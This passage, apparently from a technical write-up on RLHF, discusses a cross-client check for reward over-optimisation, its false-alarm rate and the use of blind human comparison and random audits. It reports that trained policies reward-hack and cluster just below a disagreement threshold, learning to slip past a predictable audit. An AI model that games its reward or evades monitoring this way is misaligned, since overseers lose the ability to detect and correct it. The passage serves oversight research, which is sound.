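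The check would still raise some false alarms. For example, most clients might prefer longer answers only up to a page, while a law firm wants ten pages. Before training, all the scores rise with length, but as the firm's policy writes longer answers, the other clients' scores start to fall while the firm's gold reward is still rising. The check would also miss errors that all the reward models share. If over-optimisation is rare, most alarms can be false even when the check is fairly accurate. If 10 of 200 clients are over-optimised, a check that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others would raise about 28 false alarms.

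An alarm should therefore lead people to judge that client's answers, not automatically change its reward. They should compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's without knowing which is which. The client should also have some randomly chosen answers judged. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, random audits with a gold reward were as efficient as audits triggered by disagreement between two reward models. When a disagreement threshold triggered audits during training, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, an early sign that policies can learn to avoid a predictable check.
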